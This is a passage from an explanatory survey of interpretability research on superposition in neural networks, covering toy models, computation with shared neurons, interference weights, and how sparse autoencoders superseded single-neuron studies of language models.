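Scherlis and colleagues, who worked with Redwood Research, answered the question in a 2022 paper by replacing the ReLU with a quadratic function and deriving the best weights exactly. In this model, sharing dimensions is optimal when the features' fourth moment, which measures how much of their variation comes from rare, large values, is above a threshold. For a feature that is 1 or −1 with total probability *p* and otherwise 0, the fourth moment divided by the square of the variance is 1/*p*, so rarer features are more likely to share. The boundaries in the original ReLU model still come from experiments.

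The worked example partly answers the question about dependent features. Sharing a dimension increases the expected loss by twice the probability that both features are present, so features that never occur together can share one without increasing it. Trained toy networks accordingly place anti-correlated features opposite each other and correlated features at right angles, or side by side if there isn't room. With even less room, they merge a correlated pair into a single direction.

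### Why there is no simple test

A statistical test for superposition would use a layer's activations to determine whether the layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The two-feature network shows why this is hard. Its hidden value is always −1, 0 or 1, and those values alone don't show whether the network represents two on-off features or one feature with three values. Deciding between the two requires a list of the features someone cares about.

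How much of each feature can be recovered also depends on the decoder. A linear decoder explains at most half of the variance of either feature in this network, however rare the features are. A ReLU decoder explains 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*) of it, or 99% at *p* = 0.01. Someone who tried only linear probes might therefore conclude that the layer represents both features badly.

Shi and colleagues adopt a definition from Prieto and colleagues (2026) that makes these choices explicit. Under this definition, a set of features is in superposition if each feature's direction overlaps with another's and a single decoder can recover all of them to a stated accuracy. This excludes features that are merely rotated away from the neurons. Shi and colleagues also propose counting the recoverable features per dimension, where a count above 1 means the layer has more recoverable features than dimensions. They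 found no published count of this kind for a trained network, which is the main reason it is still unclear how realistic the toy models are.

### How many features, and does scale help?

Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a long, mostly zero list of numbers from a few measurements, gives an upper limit on superposition. Elhage and colleagues used one of its results to argue that the number of features can grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions, at a rate that depends on how sparse the features are. Ignoring an unknown constant, their formula allows about 22 features per dimension if each is present 1% of the time, and about 145 if each is present 0.1% of the time.

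That bound allows powerful decoders. Shi and colleagues report that if *k* features can be present at once, the required width grows roughly with *k* for the optimisation methods of compressed sensing, but roughly with *k*² for a single linear readout that must always work. Nobody has established the exact rate for a linear map followed by a ReLU, which is closer to what one network layer can do.

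It is less clear whether the toy model's phase change is related to those in compressed sensing, where recovering a signal goes from almost certain to almost impossible as the signal becomes less sparse. The resemblance may be superficial, because the change in compressed sensing is perfectly sharp only in the limit of infinitely many dimensions, while the toy model's is sharp even with one dimension and two features, since it comes from two loss curves crossing.

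The main new work on scale is *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), by Liu and colleagues, who trained toy models with 10,240 features and found two regimes. Under weak superposition, a network with *m* dimensions represents about *m* features, and its error comes from the features it leaves out. Under strong superposition, it represents all of them, and its error comes from interference between them. If the feature directions are spread evenly, their squared overlaps average 1/*m*, so doubling *m* should halve the error.

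Liu and colleagues compared this prediction with openly released language models and found that loss fell as width to the power 0.91 (± 0.04), close to the predicted 1. If they are right, larger models still have superposition, but it adds less to their loss. However, they treated tokens as the features and looked at the final layer, so their result is weak evidence about the rest of the network. A matching exponent could also have another cause. In their toy model, the exponent changes when some features are much rarer than others, so the prediction depends on the sparsity curve that the 2022 paper wanted to estimate. This curve is easy to measure for tokens, so the question of how to estimate it is partly solved.

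Evidence from individual neurons is also mixed. Shi and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which removing one neuron that recognises a type of text raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. Larger models may spread such features over more neurons, or they may have more backup components that compensate when one neuron is removed.

### Computing with shared neurons

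Storing features is easier than computing with them. To test computation, Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 hidden neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), and would handle only 20 features. When features were sparse, the network handled many more by sharing neurons among them, though with some error.

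In one trick, a neuron reads feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −½, then writes to A's output with weight ½ and to B's with weight 2. When B is −1, the neuron's value is ½, so it adds the correct 1 to B's output and a small error of ¼ to A's. When A is 1, the neuron's value is 2, so it adds the correct 1 to A's output and an error of 4 to B's. A second neuron fires on A and pushes B's output below zero, and the final ReLU then sets it to zero.

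Two theoretical papers from 2024 studied the limits of such sharing. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni et al.) showed how one layer can compute the AND of every pair of on-or-off inputs. Each neuron receives a random subset of the inputs, adds them up and subtracts 1, so it fires only if at least two of its inputs are on. The average output of the neurons connected to both A and B indicates whether both are on. If they are, the average is 1. If A and C are on instead, only the neurons also connected to C fire. When each neuron is connected to a tenth of the inputs, the average is then about 0.1, which is easy to tell from 1.

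The number of neurons required grows only as the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of inputs, but for a million inputs, Shi and colleagues calculate that this factor alone is about 25 billion. Using one neuron for each pair would take 500 billion, but the number required by the formula also grows as the permitted error shrinks, so any saving at realistic sizes is uncertain.

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit found that a network with a few layers of width *m* can compute at most about *m*²/log *m* new sparse features, although a single layer of that width can store a number that grows exponentially with *m*. The limit arises because the weights must specify which outputs to compute. Arranging *d* outputs in an arbitrary order takes about *d* log *d* bits, and the network has only about *m*² weights. A width of 1,000 would allow roughly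 100,000 outputs, ignoring constants. The limit applies to networks that must be able to compute any function from a large family, so a network that computes one particular function can be smaller.

These constructions don't show that training finds such solutions, and a well-known example of training appearing to do so turned out to be misleading. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. It did better than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the others, and they took this as evidence of computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) traced the advantage to a connection that bypassed the neurons and slightly mixed the features, which changed the task. Without this mixing, the advantage disappeared.

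Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then removed the bypass. A network trained on squared error ignored half of the features, but one trained on the fourth power of the error shared its neurons, with each feature using five to seven of the 50. When they moved one feature's activation pattern onto another feature's neurons, the output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested. The fourth power favours sharing because it penalises a few large errors more than many moderate ones. If ignoring a feature causes an error of 1, spreading the error over all 100 features gives a lower loss than ignoring half of them when each error is below 0.71 under squared error, or below 0.84 under the fourth power.

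This is good causal evidence of computation in superposition, but only in one small network with an unusual loss. A successful probe would not be enough to extend the finding to language models, because Hänni and colleagues also showed that one can read the AND of any two inputs from a suitable random network that was never trained to compute it.

### Weights that nobody wanted

Olah and colleagues studied a consequence of superposition that neither of the 2022 lists had asked about. A researcher who has found the right features may want to read a circuit from the weights that connect them, which in the toy model are the entries of *W*ᵀ*W*. In the two-feature network, the weight is 1 from each feature to itself and −1 from each feature to the other. Setting both −1s to zero would make the network perfect, but no network with one hidden number can have those weights. Olah and colleagues call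 weights like the −1s interference weights, because they are side effects of features sharing space.

In a toy model with 128 features in 16 dimensions, the useful weights and the interference weights overlapped in size, so ignoring small weights doesn't separate them. Comparing two networks trained from different random starts helps somewhat, because the useful weights tend to be similar in both and the interference weights don't. A more direct method is to delete each weight and see whether the loss rises, but the number of weights grows with the square of the number of features, so ten million features have 100 trillion possible connections. Estimates that need less compute, such as a weight's average effect, recovered much of the useful weights' contribution in the toy models.

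The note is informal, and its authors ask readers to treat it like preliminary results at a lab meeting. They think interference may be the main obstacle to explaining a whole model from its weights, rather than its behaviour on one prompt. They also suspect researchers can ignore interference weights when studying a model's intentions, but say this needs serious scrutiny.

### Adversarial examples and control

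One reason to doubt that interference weights can be ignored is that they may let an attacker fool a network with tiny changes to its input. In a pentagon, a feature's output responds to its own input with weight 1, to its two neighbours with weight 0.31 and to the two far features with weight −0.81. The squares of these weights add up to 2.5, compared with 1 for a feature with its own dimension. A small change in the worst direction therefore causes 2.5 times as much squared error, as long as the output stays above zero. The pentagon also has 2.5 features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability in their toy models closely tracked the number of features per dimension and more than tripled as superposition formed.

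It is harder to show that the same thing happens in real networks. In a synthetic task, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) made the network wide enough to give every class its own direction, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. That control required knowing the number of classes in advance, and widening the network also gave it more capacity. Studies of adversarial training, which trains a network on such attacks, estimate the number of features in different ways and disagree about how the training changes it.

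Elhage and colleagues considered control over superposition the most important question for practical purposes. In toy models, penalising the total size of the activations removes superposition but raises the loss. Adversarial training also reduces superposition, but eliminating it took attacks whose length was 80% of the input's. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger changed the architecture and the starting weights and found that, in some limits, avoiding polysemantic neurons may not raise the loss.

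Lecomte and colleagues (2024) found that polysemantic neurons can form by accident even when there is one neuron for every feature, so adding neurons is not enough by itself to prevent them. Shi and colleagues know of no method that reduces superposition in a real network without also making the network less capable.

### Variations on the toy model

For the smallest networks, the answers to several of the list's variations follow from the calculation for two features in one dimension.

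With uneven sparsity (item 4.4), the superposed network's loss is still twice the probability that both features are present. This is lower than the loss from dropping the rarer feature whenever the more common feature is present less than half the time, however rare the other is. For features present 10% and 0.1% of the time, superposition gives a loss of 0.0002, and dropping the rarer feature gives 0.001. In larger networks, the arrangement of features also changes. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature in a pentagon more common, the others moved away from it. When they made it rare enough, the network dropped it and arranged the other four as two opposite pairs.

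Items 4.7 to 4.9 change the values a feature can take. In the superposed network, if both features are present, each reading is wrong by the smaller of the two values. Collisions therefore cause smaller errors when values vary. The table compares superposition with dropping a feature, with a bias of 0.

| Value of a feature when present | Cost of dropping one | Cost of superposition | Superposition is cheaper when |
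|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | *p* | 2*p*² | *p* < 0.50 |
| Uniform from 0.5 to 1 | 0.58*p* | 0.92*p*² | *p* < 0.64 |
| 1, 2 or 3 | 4.67*p* | 5.78*p*² | *p* < 0.81 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.33*p* | 0.33*p*² | *p* < 1 |

Item 4.1 is whether dropout makes a network prefer certain directions. The ReLU output model normally has no preference, because rotating all the feature directions together doesn't change its output. Dropout breaks this symmetry because it acts on individual neurons. Suppose a model has two neurons, each switched off half the time, and two features at right angles, of which one is present at strength 1. The lowest average squared error without a bias is 0.50 if each feature has its own neuron, and 0.43 if the features are rotated 45 degrees so that each uses both neurons. In this tiny case, dropout creates a preference for spreading features across neurons. This doesn't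 show that larger networks with many features do the same.

Items 4.10 and 4.11 replace ReLU with GELU. In the two-feature network, GELU lets a little interference through, so an absent feature reads about −0.14 instead of 0 when the other is present. Superposition is still the better solution for *p* up to just under 1/2. GELU can differ more from ReLU when its inputs are small, since GELU(*x*) + GELU(−*x*) is then close to 0.8*x*², whereas the same sum for ReLU is |*x*|. A network could use this to multiply numbers. Researchers at Redwood found that the phase diagrams differ considerably with the activation function, so the choice affects how much superposition to expect.

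Theoretical work on computation in superposition addresses two other items. Item 4.5 concerns AND and OR of pairs of inputs, and Hänni and colleagues solved a similar problem by construction. They also gave a scheme for chaining such computations over many layers, the subject of item 4.14, though part of their argument is only a sketch. Both items are only partly solved, because Nanda wanted to know what trained networks do, and a construction doesn't show that.

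### Features that are not single directions

The last few of these items, up to 4.20, involve finding counterexamples to common assumptions, including the assumption that networks represent each feature as one direction. Elhage and colleagues had described a possible non-linear code that stores two numbers between 0 and 1, *x* and *y*, as a single number. It keeps the first decimal digit of *x* and puts the digits of *y* after it, so 0.37 and 0.52 become 0.352. They suspected that networks would mostly avoid such schemes, because each layer consists largely of linear operations.

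Small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and update a single state, learn something similar. Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to memorise and repeat a sequence. The smallest networks marked each token's position by the size of its contribution instead of its direction. For example, a network might store "A, B" as A + 0.1B and "B, A" as B + 0.1A. To recover the sequence, it reads the largest part, subtracts it, and continues with what remains. This "onion representation", as they called it, is a learned counterexample of the kind Nanda wanted, though larger networks trained on the same task used separate directions.

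In language models, the known exceptions are milder. In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), Engels and colleagues found that models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Representing a circle takes a two-dimensional plane rather than a single direction, much as in the networks that learn modular addition. Shi and colleagues therefore point out that these circles are evidence only against the assumption that each feature is one-dimensional, not against the weaker idea that features occupy linear subspaces.

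Anthropic researchers found a more complicated case in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025). A language model counts the characters it has written to decide when to start a new line, and it represents the count as a position along a curve that bends through several dimensions. A method that looks for single directions would divide the curve into many pieces, each covering a short range of counts. A researcher could mistake these pieces for separate features, so the number of features in a layer also depends on whether a curve counts as one feature.

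## How did sparse dictionary methods displace the neuron problems?

More than a quarter of the problems on the 2022 list are about single neurons in language models. They are problems 1.1 to 1.8, 4.29 to 4.45, 6.27 to 6.39 and nearly all of category 9. These ranges cover 101 of the tracker's 339 rows, though a few of those rows are about something else, such as 6.28, which is about attention heads.

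Most of these items start from a neuron's top examples, the texts on which it fires most strongly. A newcomer would open Neuroscope, read the twenty texts listed for a neuron, guess what they have in common, and test the guess on new text. Nanda knew that this could mislead. Earlier researchers had found a neuron in BERT, a Google language model, whose top examples looked consistent within any one collection of text but differed between collections. The examples from trivia questions were about song lyrics, those from Wikipedia were about historical events, and those from books were about people taking things out of containers. In items 6.37 and 9.59, Nanda proposed looking for the same effect in his own small models.

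Nanda also wrote that neurons are only a means to an end for someone who wants to know which features a model has. In his post on superposition he named finding all the directions that correspond to features as a goal, but he didn't make it a numbered item. The closest item, 9.60, is to run dimensionality reduction on a layer's neuron activations and see whether the resulting directions are interpretable. Standard dimensionality reduction finds at most as many directions as there are neurons, which is too few if the layer is in superposition. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find more directions than there are neurons.

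### Two neurons, three features

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on the activations of another network. Its encoder converts a layer's activations, *x*, into a longer list of feature strengths, *f*, and its decoder converts the strengths back into activations, *x*′:

*f* = ReLU(*E*(*x* − *b*) + *a*), *x*′ = *Df* + *b*.

*E* and *D* are matrices of weights, and *a* and *b* are biases. Each column of *D* is one feature's direction, and together the columns form the dictionary. Training minimises

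the sum of the squared errors (*x* − *x*′)² + λ × the sum of the strengths in *f*.

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The second, the sparsity penalty, penalizes using many features or activating them strongly, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose a layer has two neurons. Neuron 1 fires on academic citations and HTTP requests, and neuron 2 fires on Korean text and HTTP requests, so both are polysemantic. The following encoder separates the three features, with both biases *b* set to 0.

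- Citation strength = ReLU(*n*₁ − 0.75*n*₂)
- Korean strength = ReLU(*n*₂ − 1.33*n*₁)
- HTTP strength = ReLU(3*n*₁ + 4*n*₂ − 4)

| Text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Citation | Korean | HTTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Korean | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| HTTP request | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The decoder's three directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), which reproduce the neurons exactly in all four rows.

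The sparsity penalty is the reason to have a third direction. A dictionary with only the first two could also reproduce an HTTP request perfectly, using strengths of 0.6 and 0.8. With λ = 0.1, the penalty would then be 0.14, compared with 0.10 for a dedicated HTTP feature at strength 1. The penalty works only if the directions in *D* have a fixed length. Otherwise, the autoencoder could avoid most of it by making every direction ten times longer and every strength ten times smaller.

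The example also depends on features rarely occurring together. If a citation and Korean text appear together, the neuron activations are (1, 1) and the encoder wrongly detects an HTTP request at strength 3. When features are sparse, such errors are too rare to affect training much.

### From artificial data to commercial models

In December 2022, the month Nanda began his list, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published the AI safety company Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They made artificial activations by adding up a few directions at a time from a known set, which had twice as many directions as the activations had dimensions. They then trained SAEs on these activations and checked how closely the learned directions matched the true ones.

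They had suspected that an SAE could reconstruct the data well without finding the true directions. This did happen when λ was too small, and when λ was too large, the SAE switched every feature off. For a single feature of strength 1, switching it off minimizes the loss once λ reaches 2. But λ could vary by almost a factor of ten between these extremes, and within that range the SAE recovered the true directions almost completely. Dictionaries with up to eight times too many features also worked.

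Nobody knows the true directions in a real model, so the three researchers proposed indirect checks, such as training dictionaries of different sizes and seeing whether they agreed. They reasoned that the dictionaries would be unlikely to agree unless they had found the true directions. When they tried their method on a small six-layer language model, the results looked quite different from those on artificial data, and they couldn't tell whether it had worked. They published anyway so that others could take it up. Trenton Bricken at Anthropic was one of those who repeated the artificial-data experiment, according to *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*.

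The method also worked on language models. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs mainly on the residual streams of two small Pythia models. They asked a language model to describe each feature, then scored how well the description predicted when the feature fired. SAE features scored higher on average than directions from principal component analysis and other standard techniques. The advantage was large in early layers and almost gone in the last one. Individual scores varied widely. The first five features in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

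Their causal evidence came from the indirect object identification (IOI) task. They ran a model on two sentences that differed in the indirect object, then edited the first sentence's features towards the second's, a few at a time. Matching the model's predictions on the second sentence took fewer edits with SAE features than with principal components. They also found a feature that fires only on apostrophes. Subtracting it mostly lowered the logit of "s", as in "let's". However, the main comparison is only indirect evidence against using neurons as units, because the coordinates of the residual stream aren't neurons and there is little reason to expect features to line up with them.

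In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) compared features with MLP neurons. They trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, one of which responded to a mixture of citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They then trained SAEs on 8 billion of the transformer's MLP activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and examined one with 4,096 features in detail. One of the researchers rated a sample of features and neurons for interpretability on a 14-point scale. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't form a hypothesis about it, and the median feature scored 12.

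Bricken and colleagues first tried older algorithms for finding sparse dictionaries, but these overfitted. They also worried that a very powerful algorithm might find features that the model couldn't access. An SAE's encoder does roughly what one MLP layer can do, so the features it finds are more likely to be available to the model. The researchers had no single metric for whether an SAE was working, and relied on a mixture of inspection and indirect measures.

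The result changed expectations. *What are polysemantic neurons*, an introduction on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Chris Olah, who led Anthropic's interpretability research, calling superposition "now primarily an engineering problem". It adds that others, including Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, were more sceptical of the method.

In May 2024, Anthropic described three SAEs for a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. One feature fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on images of the bridge. When the researchers held its activation at ten times its usual maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge. In June, OpenAI described an SAE with 16 million features for GPT-4. Google DeepMind, where Nanda now led the interpretability team, then released several hundred SAEs for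 its open Gemma 2 models, so newcomers no longer had to train their own.

Nanda later added a note to the top of his 2022 post on superposition, recommending that readers look at the work on sparse autoencoders because "it substantially changes the landscape of what problems matter here".

### Three items, and what replaced them

The table gives the outcome for the main groups of neuron items.

| Items | Request | Outcome |
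|---|---|---|
| 1.1, 1.2, 1.5, 4.32 | Reverse-engineer a neuron or one of its features | Superseded |
| 4.31 | Find every neuron that represents a feature | Superseded |
| 4.35, 4.36 | Probe for a feature and compare the probe with single neurons | Partly solved |
| 4.37–4.41, 9.52, 9.53 | Compare neurons in models with different activation functions | Superseded |
| 4.42–4.44 | Remove superposition by widening the MLP layer | Superseded |
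| 6.34 | Study a neuron's weaker examples as well as its strongest | Partly solved |
| 6.39 | See whether a language model can spot the pattern in a neuron's top examples | Solved |
| 9.4, 9.25, 9.34 | Find neurons that detect word sequences, clear the residual stream or track position | Partly solved |
| 9.45 | Find a truly monosemantic neuron | Partly solved |
| 9.47 | Find a feature that several neurons represent | Solved |

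From 9.14 onwards, problem numbers on the tracker's page for category 9, *Learned Features in Language Models*, are one higher than in Nanda's post, so 9.47 here is 9.46 in the post.

The new method answers a reworded version of item 4.31. In an SAE, a feature's direction gives the neurons that represent it and their weights. The HTTP feature in the example is 0.6 of neuron 1 and 0.8 of neuron 2. The direction also shows how sparse or diffuse the representation is, because 1 divided by the sum of the fourth powers of the weights is roughly the number of neurons involved. This is 1 for a feature with its own neuron, 1.85 for the HTTP feature and 512 for a feature spread evenly over 512 neurons. Unlike a sparse probe, an SAE has to account for neurons that duplicate each other, because it must reconstruct the whole layer.

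Nanda had suggested checking the list by patching only those neurons to see whether the model could still detect the feature. In the example, patching both neurons would also destroy the citation and Korean features, so subtracting the feature's direction is more precise. The drawback of the new wording is that the SAE determines the feature. Someone studying first names may find several features, such as one for names in dialogue and another for names in bylines, each with its own list of neurons. Larger dictionaries tend to split features more finely.

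Item 9.47 was a search for an example of a feature that doesn't correspond to any single neuron, and sparse dictionary methods make that search unnecessary. If a dictionary of 4,096 features for 512 neurons is even roughly right, at least 3,584 of the features must share neurons, because at most 512 can each have a neuron to themselves. Bricken and colleagues examined several features in detail and argued that they have specific causal effects without corresponding to any single neuron, which is enough to call the item solved.

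Item 4.42 is to train a one- or two-layer language model with 100 times as many MLP neurons as residual stream dimensions, and see whether superposition disappears. Nobody seems to have published this experiment as posed, but Bricken and colleagues explain why removing superposition might not make neurons interpretable. When they forced models to use few neurons at a time, even only one, the neurons were still polysemantic.

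Their explanation uses a single neuron that is either on or off. Exactly one of four features, A to D, is present at a time, each equally often, and each determines the next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3 = 0.82. If the neuron fires on A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2 = 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though a neuron that represents "A or B" involves no superposition.

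With four neurons, the model could give each feature its own neuron and reduce the loss to zero. So the example doesn't rule out Nanda's idea for a wide enough layer. But language has so many rare features that a wider layer might just give the model room for more of them, as Nanda suspected. An SAE is also a very wide, sparse layer, but researchers add it after the model is trained. It doesn't have to predict the next token, so it avoids this pressure towards polysemantic neurons.

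The same finding weakened the case for items 4.37 to 4.41, which mostly concern SoLU, an activation function Anthropic designed in 2022 so that a few neurons would dominate each activation and be easier to interpret. Comparing SoLU neurons with ordinary ones mattered more when changing the architecture looked like a way to solve the whole problem.

Researchers kept the goal of the reverse-engineering problems but studied sparse autoencoder (SAE) features instead of neurons. *Case studies in reverse engineering sparse autoencoder* describes work from a training programme that Nanda mentored in the winter of 2023–24. It explains how two of his small models, with one and two layers, compute particular SAE features. Each feature depends on many neurons, each with its own non-linear cut-off, so the researchers replaced the MLP layer with a linear approximation that holds near one input. In one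 example, an HTTP request activates both of the neurons that feed an HTTP feature. If these are ReLU neurons without biases, the feature's strength is 3 times neuron 1's input plus 4 times neuron 2's, minus 4. This formula corresponds to a single direction in the residual stream, which the researchers can trace back to attention heads and tokens. The formula changes on text where only neuron 2 fires, so each explanation covers only some inputs. The researchers checked their explanations against causal methods, but took only first steps towards explanations that hold for every input.

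### Neuron studies that went ahead anyway

Some researchers continued to study neurons, partly because finding them takes no extra training. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues applied sparse probes to more than 100 features in seven models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Early layers often represented a feature, such as a common two-word phrase, with a combination of polysemantic neurons. Some middle-layer neurons seemed dedicated to one property of the context, such as whether the text is in French. The French neuron is a good candidate for item 9.45, though showing that a neuron is monosemantic over its whole range is harder than showing that it detects French well.

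*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) compared copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting weights, looking for neurons in different copies that fired on the same tokens across 100 million tokens of text. Only 1% to 5% of neurons had such a match, and these usually had a clear interpretation. The related items 4.40 and 9.54 are to compare Nanda's twin models, which have different activation functions. He had guessed that their neurons would be totally different. The low share of matches suggests he was mostly right, since even copies with the same activation function had few neurons in common.

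Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied Meta's OPT models, with up to 66 billion parameters, in *Neurons in Large Language Models*. These models use ReLU, so it is easy to tell when a neuron is completely off. In some early layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons never fired on a large and varied collection of text. Many of the others detected particular tokens or short sequences of tokens, the kind of neuron sought in item 9.4. Some of these neurons promoted likely next tokens and also removed the information about the token that had triggered them. This removal is close to the memory management in item 9.25. Voita and colleagues also found neurons that respond to a token's position regardless of the text, as in item 9.34.

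Newcomers also tried some of the original problems. *Experiments in Superposition*, by Thaman, Rigg and colleagues, was inspired by the list's section on superposition. They searched for neuron superposition in small models trained on simple children's stories and built a version of Neuroscope for those models.

### Language models that label neurons

Item 6.39 is to find out whether GPT-3 can spot the pattern in a neuron's top examples. Researchers at OpenAI tried this with GPT-4 on every neuron of the largest GPT-2 model, 307,200 in all. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, published the results in May 2023. Their method has three steps:

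1. GPT-4 reads texts marked with the neuron's activations and writes a short explanation.
2. GPT-4 reads other texts with only the explanation to go on, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
3. The score is based on the correlation between the predicted and real activations, where 1 is a perfect match.

More than 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. According to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations captured over half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly and that GPT-4's explanations were worse than people's. Most of the neurons GPT-4 explained well were not very interesting.

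Polysemanticity alone could produce many of the low scores. Suppose a neuron fires equally strongly and equally often on *n* unrelated features, all rare, and the explanation names just one of them. Even with perfect predictions for that feature, the correlation is only about 1/√*n*, or 0.71 for two features and 0.5 for four. We therefore can't tell from a low score alone whether GPT-4 missed the pattern, the neuron has several patterns, or the pattern is too complicated for a short description. OpenAI got higher scores from models trained with different activation functions, which gives some support to the SoLU idea.

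The experiment answers item 6.39 by showing that a language model can spot the pattern, but only for a small share of neurons. The question was about GPT-3's ability, so no causal test was necessary. Explaining what a neuron does would take more than spotting the pattern. A neuron that fires on full stops might help the model capitalise the next word or count sentences, and the pattern would be the same in either case.

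The method soon proved more useful for SAE features, which number in the millions, too many for people to label. Within months, Cunningham and colleagues used it to show that their features were easier to explain than the alternatives. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, later made the scoring cheaper. Instead of predicting an activation for every token, the language model is given a handful of texts and identifies which ones should activate the feature. In a variant called fuzzing, certain tokens in the texts are marked, and the model checks whether the marks are in the right places. The activating texts come from each tenth of the feature's activation range, not only the top. Nanda had proposed something similar for neurons in item 6.34.

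The test that takes less compute is also easier to pass with an overly broad label. If a feature fires only on French recipes, the label "French text" will usually separate its examples from randomly chosen texts, because few random texts are in French. To catch the mistake, the test would have to include French texts on other subjects.

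## Did sparse dictionaries answer what the neuron problems asked?

People who worked on the neuron problems wanted to know what a unit represents, how the network computes it, and, for items such as 4.31, whether the list of units is complete. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) replaced neurons with learned directions as the units to study, but the same questions apply to directions. SAE features are easier to label than neurons. There is much less evidence that they are the units the model itself uses, and nobody has yet trained a complete dictionary.

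### Different sizes, different features

In 2022, the Conjecture researchers suggested training dictionaries of different sizes and checking whether they agreed. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, using eight SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 features, all for one layer of GPT-2 Small. They copied features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If a copied feature improved the reconstruction, the smaller SAE had been missing something. If it made the reconstruction worse, it duplicated something the smaller SAE already had.

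Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the SAE with 768 features, and the other 879 had one. One of the 657 fires on "make sure", and its cosine similarity to the nearest feature in the smaller SAE is only about 0.3. The reconstruction error was still falling at the largest size, though by then doubling the dictionary reduced it by only 6%. Much larger dictionaries are incomplete too. When OpenAI ran GPT-4 on the reconstructions from its SAE with 16 million features, it predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

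The sparsity penalty also causes larger dictionaries to merge features that smaller ones keep apart. Suppose a layer represents "blue" and "square" as two directions at right angles, each at strength 1. If a dictionary has a feature for each, the penalty on a blue square is 2λ. If it has a single "blue square" feature pointing halfway between the two, that feature has a strength of 1.41 and the penalty is 1.41λ. With three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary might learn the six separate features and a large one the nine combinations, even if colour and shape are independent in the data.

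To test whether this happens, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a first one, which had 49,152 features. The second SAE approximated each direction as a sum of about four directions from a dictionary of 2,304. For example, a feature for Albert Einstein was split into features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words that begin with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the original feature out of five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task.

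### Different seeds, different features

Two SAEs of the same size, trained on the same data, can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched features one-to-one between SAEs to maximize average similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

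In a small Pythia model, two SAEs with about 33,000 features each shared 42% of them. In Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 features each shared 30%. Paulo and Belrose then trained nine SAEs on the Pythia model, and about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these were still easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1.

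The overlap was higher in SAEs trained with the original penalty on total activation strength than in TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active on each token. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries, had found more than 90% overlap.

The disagreement may matter less than these percentages suggest. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another training run. The stable features accounted for most of the SAE's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones mostly fired on rare surface patterns in the text, and each contributed little. They also tended to lie in the same subspaces across runs, even though their individual directions differed.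 We would expect this if the model uses a plane without preferred axes, as it does for the circle of weekdays, and each SAE picks its own axes. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the distinct features from several runs to build more stable SAEs that explained as much variance. Still, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that SAEs can behave alike without containing the same features.

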